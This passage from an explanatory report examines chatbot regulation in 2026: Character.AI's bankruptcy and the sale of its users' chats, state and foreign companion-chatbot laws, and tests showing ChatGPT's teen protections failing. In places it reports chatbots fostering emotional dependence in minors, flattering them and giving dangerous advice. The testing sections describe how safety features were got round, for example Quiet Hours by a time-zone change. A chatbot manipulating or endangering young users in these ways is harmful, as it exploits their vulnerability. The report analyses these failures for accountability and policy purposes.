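In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms. The agreement covered Garcia's case and four related ones, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The four were probably the Texas families' suit and the three from September 2025.

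The public does not know how much the families received or whether the company promised them anything about the product. Any promises would matter more to other users than the money, but normally only the families could enforce them. If the company agreed to keep minors out of open-ended chat, a parent choosing an app could not rely on that agreement.

The settlements also made it less likely that internal documents about the company's 2024 changes would become public. But some families' suits were ongoing in June 2026, so other plaintiffs might still obtain them.

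### State suits and investigations

Kentucky sued Character Technologies under state consumer-protection and privacy laws on 8 January 2026, within days of the settlement news. This was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, and came almost five months before Florida sued OpenAI. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices, and of marketing the app as a harmless way to "connect, learn, and tell stories". The complaint alleges that the chatbot's human-like design drew users into emotional attachment and that weak safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm.

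The ban on minors did not protect the company from Kentucky's suit, because a state can seek penalties for what a company did before it changed its product. Kentucky also sued the company's two founders, which became more important when the company went bankrupt and they did not. Pennsylvania later sued the company too.

Other states were still investigating. Several, including Illinois and Massachusetts, had begun after Garcia sued in 2024 and had identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026; Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). But after almost two years, these investigations had not led to an order requiring the company to keep its limits on minors.

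### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and said it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid.

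A court application of 13 October blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Adams filed a sworn declaration with figures the same day.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month |
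| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million, or about $2.5 million a month |
| Revenue, August 2026 (the highest month) | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | About $8 million to $9 million |

These figures show that the company would have lost money even without any lawsuits. If it had matched its best month for revenue in every month from January to August 2026, it would have taken in $42.4 million. Computing cost $13.7 million more than that. Computing and salaries together cost at least $33.4 million more than that, before legal fees.

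The company had already cut its computing bill roughly in half since 2024 by moving to cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models (models that anyone can download) instead of building its own from scratch. It introduced advertising in mid-2025, and by August 2026 it was earning about $2.5 million a month from advertisements and $2.8 million from subscriptions.

The company would probably have gone bankrupt even without the ban on minors. Minors held about a tenth of its US accounts, but to cover computing and staff alone, it needed almost 80% more revenue than it earned in its best month. Revenue also peaked after the ban. Monthly users fell from about 20 million in February 2025 to about 12 million in the declaration, but the company does not say whether it counted the 12 million before or after it removed minors from open-ended chat. Some adults may have left because of the advertisements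 or the cheaper models.

Lawsuits could still have contributed by deterring investors, because a company that loses $8 million a month needs continued funding to survive. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, the lawsuits and regulators did scare investors away. OpenAI has attracted capital despite facing many suits over deaths, but it is much larger and has far better prospects. The risk of unknown damages may have been enough to deter a lender from funding a small company that had never made a steady profit.

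Adams is also a senior managing director at the firm that the company proposed as its financial adviser, so he has little need to defend the company's earlier managers. But he has a reason to mention legal risk, which helps explain why the company wanted to sell through a bankruptcy court. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. The accounts support that description. The lawsuits may have determined when the company ran out of money, but the accounts do not show that they caused it to fail.

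### Disney's part in the bankruptcy

The lawsuits may explain the form of the sale better than they explain the company's losses. Disney, which had told Character Technologies in 2025 to stop using Disney characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. According to a *Wired* report summarised in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could get this technology, including safety tools, without the lawsuits.

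Some of the court papers fit that report. Disney and Character Technologies signed a transition services agreement on 18 September, 24 days before the bankruptcy, according to the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had also hired Character Technologies' previous chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy filing. These facts show that the two companies had planned the deal before the filing, but not which of them first proposed bankruptcy.

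If *Wired* is right, the families' suits had an effect their lawyers cannot have wanted, because the threat of liability led a rich buyer to take the useful parts of the company without the liability instead of acquiring the whole company.

### The states' objections to the sale

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general sent the court a notice about the app's safety and privacy. They wanted any sale to protect children and other users. They stressed that the company had adopted its ban on minors voluntarily. They called the limits incomplete and said a future owner could get around or reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General. They also set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data.

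Their first dispute was over the bidding rules for the auction. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia objected on 23 October, eight more states joined them on 28 October, and Florida joined separately. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, also objected. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule all the objections, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

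Disney therefore remained the "stalking horse", the bidder whose early offer sets a minimum price for others. It was entitled to $700,000 if another bidder took its place, and a rival had to offer at least $21.7 million. The revised rules postponed the auction from 23 November to 1 December and dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The papers do not show who asked for the clause to be dropped.

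The judge signed the bidding order on 4 November. Despite this defeat for the states, what a buyer could do with the app remained open until the court considered the sale itself. The next day, the company filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the states' nine conditions. Under the contract, an attorney general's investigation would not count as a serious problem with the assets. Any protection for users would have to come from another source, such as the order approving the sale (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

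### The chats of 2.1 million minors' accounts

On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app itself, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The package included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

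These records are unusually sensitive because some characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors, and users told them about self-harm, eating disorders and thoughts of suicide. The proposed contract did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the records. The company also asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy.

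Forty-two attorneys general opposed the deal in late November. They asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder and to deny it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. At a minimum, they wanted the sale to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They argued that state law barred the company from selling chats that users had written as minors, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws required.

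California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised users that it would not sell their data. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, a bankruptcy court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. Much depends on the policy's exact wording, because many companies reserve the right to transfer data when they sell the business.

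The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the auction only if the company named its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Regulators now know whom to question, which helps users only indirectly.

### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid that the company valued at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, almost two and a half times the opening offer. The purchase includes the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Together the two cash payments equal about five months of the company's losses at the August rate. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

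Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the deal would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, and said adults' chats would move with the app so that adults could keep their accounts and characters.

The attorneys general very probably got minors' accounts excluded. The opening contract did not exclude these accounts, the attorneys general asked for the exclusion, and the company announced it eight days after Bonta made their opposition public. Bad publicity in the same week may have helped.

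The exclusion can cover only the minors whom the company has identified, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could pass to the buyer if the age checks missed it. The states also wanted to protect what people wrote as minors, and somebody who confided in a character at 16 may now be 18. About 19 million adult accounts would transfer, some with equally intimate conversations. The company did not promise to delete the minors' data it keeps.

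Judge Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a reserve bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### What would bind a new owner

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits and debt collection against the company, which is called a stay. A family still suing Character Technologies would have to make a claim in the bankruptcy or ask the judge to lift the stay. Judges can lift it for good cause, but they routinely give a company some time at the start of the case, according to training material from the American Bankruptcy Institute. The stay does not automatically protect Google or the founders. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of opioid maker Purdue Pharma that a bankruptcy plan cannot release such outsiders from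 claims without the claimants' consent.

Bankruptcy restricts states' lawsuits less than families'. A state can generally continue a suit to enforce its consumer-protection law, although it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky could still seek an injunction against Character Technologies. But once the company has sold the app, an injunction against the company would not change what teenagers see, and Kentucky might have to start again with the new owner.

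The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Creditors, including families with unsettled claims, must then seek payment from the sale money instead of from the buyer. The buyer is still responsible for what it does with the app after the sale, so if the app harms a teenager next year, the teenager could sue the buyer. This should give the buyer some reason to be careful, even though it won't have to pay for most of the old company's mistakes.

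A buyer can drop a voluntary safeguard even more easily than it can avoid the seller's debts, because nobody has a legal right to the safeguard. The buyer acquires the age-prediction software with the other assets and can switch it off.

| Safeguard or promise | Where it comes from | What could bind the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No open-ended chat for under-18s | The company's own decision | A term in the sale order, or a law that requires it |
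| No transfer of minors' accounts | The terms of the sale | The contract, and the sale order if it includes the term |
| "High safety and privacy standards" | The company's announcement about the buyer | Nothing directly, but false assurances to users could be deceptive |
| Crisis procedures, and break reminders for minors | California's SB 243 | The statute, for users in California |
| Any promises about the product in the families' settlements | Confidential agreements | Probably nothing, unless the buyer takes over the agreements |

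California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires protections in chats with minors but does not prohibit those chats. A buyer could comply with it and still reopen open-ended chat to 13-year-olds, so the ban depends largely on the owner's choice.

The new owner would have a financial reason to readmit minors. It is paying for an app that loses money every month and earns nearly half its revenue from advertisements, and active users spend an average of about two hours a day on it. Doing so would probably increase both the number of users and the time they spend on the app. The risk of new lawsuits and the attention of 42 attorneys general are reasons not to, but that attention may fade after the sale.

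The bankruptcy judge could make the ban binding by requiring the buyer, as a condition of the sale, to keep under-18s out of open-ended chat, submit its age checks to outside testing and impose the same terms on any later buyer. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is a partial precedent. After more than two dozen states challenged the sale, the buyer promised to honour the company's privacy policy and let customers delete their data. But bankruptcy judges have less experience of deciding how a chatbot should treat teenagers than of handling customer data.

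Stricter terms could also lower the sale price. A bankruptcy sale is meant to raise as much money as possible for creditors, who may include families whose children the app allegedly harmed. Those families would receive less if the judge made the app less profitable to protect other children. The states could have kept that choice from reaching a bankruptcy judge by putting the ban in a binding settlement with Character Technologies while it was still solvent, with a term requiring any buyer to accept it.

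## How jurisdictions differ in law, speed and results

A statute binds whoever owns a chatbot, including someone who buys it at a bankruptcy auction. When South Korea and Italy issued their first orders, hardly any statutes dealt with chatbots. By December 2026, all six jurisdictions in the table had laws covering at least some chatbots.

| | Legal basis | Who may act | Must someone prove harm first? | Tests and documents | Maximum penalty | From complaint to product change |
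|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Consumer-protection law, product liability, state companion laws | FTC, states, injured users | Yes for damages, usually not for state penalties | Subpoenas, 6(b) orders, discovery | No overall cap | One month (ChatGPT's parental controls) to a year (Character.AI's ban on minors) |
| EU, with Italy | Data protection, Digital Services Act, AI Act | National authorities, European Commission | No | On demand; yearly audits of the largest platforms | 4%, 6% or 7% of turnover, depending on the law | Four weeks (ChatGPT in Italy) |
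| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, data protection | Ofcom, ICO | No | On demand | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher | Three days (Grok's first limits) to 47 days (My AI's new risk assessment) |
| Australia | Online Safety Act, industry codes, Digital Duty of Care Act | eSafety | No | On demand, with published findings | A$109.2 million | Under five months (Chai) |
| South Korea | Privacy law, AI Basic Act | Privacy commission, science ministry | No | On demand | 3% of turnover, or 10% for the gravest privacy breaches | About 21 months (Luda's new model) |
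| China | Rules on generative and human-like AI, privacy law | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | No | Security assessment before some launches | 5% of turnover for privacy breaches; suspension of the service | No well-documented case |

The times in the last column come from only one or two episodes each. They also run from different starting points and mix easy changes with hard ones, so they do not show that British law works faster than American law. The column on harm is more reliable, and it shows that only the American system depends heavily on lawsuits in which the plaintiff must prove an injury.

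### Companion laws in New York, California and ten other states

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. It requires a company that runs an AI companion to tell users at the start of each conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The company must also look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer people to a crisis service. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains that users cannot sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. A year of violations could cost up to about $5.5 million. That could ruin a small companion company, but ChatGPT earned that much about every two hours in spring 2026.

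California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referrals to a helpline. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more people in crisis, better detection or more false alarms.

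Under California's SB 243, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law contains no civil penalties, according to the Daily Journal. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said in 2025 that she would not hesitate to act against unsafe AI products, WSHU (2025) reported. But neither state appears to have announced a case under its companion law by early December 2026. The states that sued OpenAI relied mainly on older consumer-protection law.

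Ten more states have passed companion chatbot laws. Hawaii's is in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. Most give minors extra protection only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexual content.

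Connecticut has the strictest standard. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Elsewhere, a company can usually comply by taking reasonable precautions. No language model is perfectly reliable, so a cautious company might have to bar minors altogether in Connecticut.

### Adam's Law in California

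California rewrote its rules within a year. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027, according to the text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

A company must determine each user's age or give every user most of the protections for children. It determines age mainly from an age bracket that the operating system or app store supplies. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering the child excessively. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can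 sue over actual harm.

The law also requires independent audits and pre-release safety assessments, both of which 42 attorneys general had requested in December 2025. The audit requirement is weaker than it sounds because the first audit is not due until January 2029, the company pays the auditor, and the attorney general automatically receives only a summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which would cover a company the size of Character Technologies.

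The June version of SB 1119 was stricter than the final text. It required yearly audits, sent the full reports to the attorney general and gave researchers some access to the data. It also required a company to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk to a child. Under the final text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm may connect the child to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. If it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, one of the bill's authors said they had negotiated with stakeholders for months. Industry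 probably influenced the final version, although these documents do not show who asked for which change.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had tried to shape California's rules more directly by proposing a ballot measure on chatbots with Common Sense Media. They halted it after child-safety groups criticised it. The committee says that SB 1119 built on the proposal. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has also been helping to write state chatbot laws, and technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products.

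The final text appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for children. It repeals SB 243's specific duties towards known minors, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Until then, companies would still need crisis protocols but wouldn't have to remind children to take breaks.

### Australia's notices and codes

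On 16 October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, sent compulsory notices to four AI companion companies: Character Technologies, Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes Nomi. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, report that a company that did not answer risked a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The questions overlapped with those the FTC had asked a month earlier, and Character Technologies received both sets. eSafety published its findings about five months later and named the companies. The FTC appears to have published nothing from its study.

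Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi all lacked robust age checks between July and September 2025, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when their prompts mentioned self-harm. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it. The companies supplied these answers themselves, and eSafety did not assess how well their detection tools worked. eSafety asked for error rates, but a regulator can only compel a company to hand over measurements it has made, and Chub AI had none and Nomi had stopped recording some of them.

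Chub AI responded by leaving Australia. eSafety connects the withdrawal to its engagement with the company, but Chub AI began blocking Australian users on 1 October, 15 days before the formal notice. Before the block, Australians who searched for certain companions saw a message with advice to use a VPN because the law restricted some content.

Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia. Most of the country's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect the next day. These industry codes, which eSafety can enforce, require companies to prevent children from reaching pornography and material about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The timing suggests that the codes, more than the notice, prompted Chai's change. But a subscription is a crude age check, since a teenager may have access to a payment card.

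Character.AI added age checks for Australians in early 2026 and ended chat for under-18s there. The codes may have influenced the checks, but the company had already announced the chat ban for minors in October 2025, largely under American pressure. Nomi told eSafety that it had improved its age checks or intended to.

Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, according to *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026). A lower house amendment had extended the bill to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them. The amendment did not ban children from using chatbots, according to *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* (Telecompaper). *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia* (Mills, 2026) put the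 bill's maximum penalty at A$109.2 million. The first powers to take effect include orders to remove or block nudification services, according to *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* (Telecompaper).

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This duty could help someone who has been convinced by a chatbot character that it is human, but it does little for a person who knows ChatGPT is a machine and confides in it anyway.

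A stricter part of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities such as age in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressures a lonely child to keep talking might break this ban. An authority would have to show that the system materially distorted behaviour and that significant harm was reasonably likely, but not that a child had been harmed. No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company under the ban.

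Since October 2025, a national rule in Italy has required children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Italy's competition authority has also used consumer law against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The authority opened its case in June 2025 and closed it around the end of the year, after the company promised clearer warnings.

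The Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot mainly when the chatbot is part of an online platform or search engine. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face the strictest duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Grok is subject to these duties to the extent that it is part of X. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. But OpenAI could argue that the search rules don't apply to most of ChatGPT, because a private conversation about despair is not much like a search.

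The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It covers chatbots that search the web, let users share material with each other or publish pornography, but not every private conversation with a companion chatbot. This is why Ofcom could investigate X, but not xAI, over Grok's images. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is illegal in the UK, so the extension could cover some of the worst replies, but flattery and emotional dependence are not illegal. In January 2026 Ofcom used its existing powers to begin investigating Novi, a companion service, over age checks for pornography.

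### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. However, the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The privacy law that the commission used against Luda remains the greater threat to a chatbot company, though it covers only the misuse of personal data.

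China intervenes earliest. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and engages users emotionally. The draft required companies to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and have a human take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

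These rules address emotional dependence more directly than most Western laws do. But the same system requires companies to censor political speech, and officials publish little that would let outsiders judge whether vulnerable users are safer. If staff took over a chat from the AI, they would also read some of a person's most private conversations, in a country where the police can demand them.

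### Federal pre-emption in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The order also told officials to draft a federal bill, but not to propose that it pre-empt, or override, state child-safety laws.

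In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. No court has settled the dispute. Colorado had replaced its act in May, before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

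Congress could pre-empt state laws, but its members disagree on how far to go. A House draft in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a federal duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Separate child-safety bills, some covering chatbots, have advanced in both chambers, but several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

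The argument for one national rule is strongest when state laws conflict or require different products in different states. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes their obligations as increasingly fragmented. Small companies have to review the same statutes as Google, even if they have only seven employees. A national rule could also help users in the 38 states that have no companion chatbot law, because a child's protection should not depend on which state the child lives in.

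Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not passed the national rule that would replace them. The FTC is investigating, but the states have brought the government lawsuits over how chatbots treat children. Different laws also let legislators compare approaches. If Connecticut's standard drives useful homework tools out of the state, other states can decide not to adopt it. The twelve companion laws overlap enough that a company could satisfy most of them with one crisis protocol.

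Much of this disagreement would disappear if Congress set a minimum and let states exceed it. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general consumer-protection law and protections for minors, so the suits against OpenAI and most of Adam's Law would probably survive. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand in the three restricted areas. Somebody would then have to decide which laws are stricter, which would be hard when a law has tougher audit rules but weaker incident-reporting rules.

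*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. This makes broad pre-emption of state laws less likely, but the president can still veto a bill that leaves those laws in place.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

A lawmaker who wants chatbot companies to check ages can require the checks or let injured children sue companies that lack them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checks would cost a companion chatbot company $6 million a year, including lost business, and prevent two injuries that each cause $10 million of harm. If the company has a 20% chance of having to pay in full for each injury, the checks save it an expected $4 million. The company would be better off financially without the checks, even though they would prevent $20 million of harm.

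Now suppose a statute sets a penalty of $5,000 per affected child, and 10,000 children use the app. The company could face a $50 million penalty whether or not anyone is hurt. Even a 20% chance of enforcement makes the expected penalty $10 million, so the company has reason to add the checks.

The same statute could be wasteful for a mathematics tutor that discusses nothing else. If the checks cost the company $200,000 and prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million injury, their expected benefit is only $10,000. Every adult user also loses some privacy. Liability would let the company skip the checks, while a statute has to define in advance which chatbots are harmless enough to exempt.

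Liability can also adapt better than fixed rules as technology improves. Italy required Replika to add an age gate in 2023, and its developer, Luka, built one that a child could easily get around. A jury can ask whether a company used the best reasonable method available at the time, though the verdict comes years later and companies may struggle to draw a general standard from it. American companies can also challenge a statute before it takes effect. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic sites in 2025, but a law covering chatbots that mostly help with homework would restrict much more lawful speech.

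Australia's experience supports setting rules for small companies before harm occurs. Its notices and codes reached Chai and Nomi, which had attracted far less litigation than Character.AI, without an injured Australian child having to sue. Rules are also more useful than lawsuits against a company that cannot pay damages, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed. Someone must still enforce the rules, though, and a foreign company can withdraw from Australia, as Chub AI did.

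Adam's Law combines the two approaches by setting duties in advance and letting families sue over harm. It does not excuse a company from liability under other laws. A parent in Garcia's position could show that the company lacked a safeguard the statute requires, instead of having to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have built it.

### Whether a change made for one country spreads

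| Change | Main source of pressure | Where the company applied it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's birth-date gate, 2023 | Italy | Italy |
| ChatGPT's setting to keep chats out of training, 2023 | Possibly Italy | Worldwide |
| Chub AI's withdrawal, 2025 | Australia | Australia |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors, 2025–26 | United States | Announced for all; in Australia by early 2026 |
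| Grok's refusals of sexualised images, 2026 | Several countries | Worldwide, according to xAI |
| Meta's withdrawal of AI characters from teenagers, 2026 | United States | Worldwide |
| Chai's end to free access, 2026 | Australia | Australia |

Companies do not always apply a safety change in every country. Changes to a chatbot's replies tend to spread to other countries, probably because running a separate version for each one is more work. Age gates, payment requirements and service withdrawals are easier to confine to one country, and companies have a financial reason to confine them because they reduce use.

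Meta and Character.AI limited minors' access far beyond the United States, but the pressure came from their home country, where they faced the most lawsuits. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it is based on only seven changes, some of which had several causes. If it holds, companies will probably extend Adam's Law's limits on romance and flattery to children everywhere, but apply its two-hour daily limit only in California.

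## What tests and usage data show about user protection

By late 2026 chatbot companies had announced age checks, parental alerts, crisis referrals and limits on romantic conversations, and some laws required them. A chatbot with these safeguards may still answer a distressed teenager much as it did before, and even if its answers improve, the number of people harmed may not fall. Researchers have tested the features and scored tens of thousands of conversations, but no published study appears to have measured whether fewer people are harmed.

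### Features that exist but do not work

Social media companies announced safety tools for teenagers before chatbot companies did, and the results have been discouraging. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, worked with academics and child-safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's tools. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, they judged that 30 (64%) did not work or no longer existed, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content. The testers were critics of Meta, but even if they misjudged half of the failures, about a third of the tools would still have failed.

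ChatGPT's parental alerts did poorly in Common Sense Media tests that bear on Oregon's suit. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute linked each of more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's. Testers then posed as four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour, disclosing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few messages. No alert arrived, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long, which weakens the evidence that the alerts failed.

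In the institute's main tests, which lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) uses the least flattering ratio in its headline, although 199 of those prompts did not call for a crisis resource and a parent needs only one timely alert. The article reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

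The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that. If it is true, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without a parent hearing of it. Some mental-health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes in the institute's tests, which shows that faster alerts are possible.

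Other features were easy to avoid. A teenager could get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. They never appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework, a reminder about studying appeared in 91% of cases, and ChatGPT then did the homework every time.

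### Age checks and parental controls in practice

Most of these protections depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT asked only for a typed birthday and kept answering accounts that mentioned a teenager's age. OpenAI has since added age prediction, but the Youth AI Safety Institute could not trigger it. Over seven days, its testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and also said they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT commented on what people are like "at 13" but never switched the accounts to teenage mode.

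That result is hard to reconcile with the reported 12% error rate for minors. If the testers had used four accounts and the system had a 12% chance of missing each one, it would have missed all four only about once in 5,000 tries. The testers' accounts may have looked unusual because they were used intensively for a week, while real teenagers use ChatGPT for months. The system may also miss minors who lie about their birth date much more often than minors in general, and they are the ones it is most important to catch.

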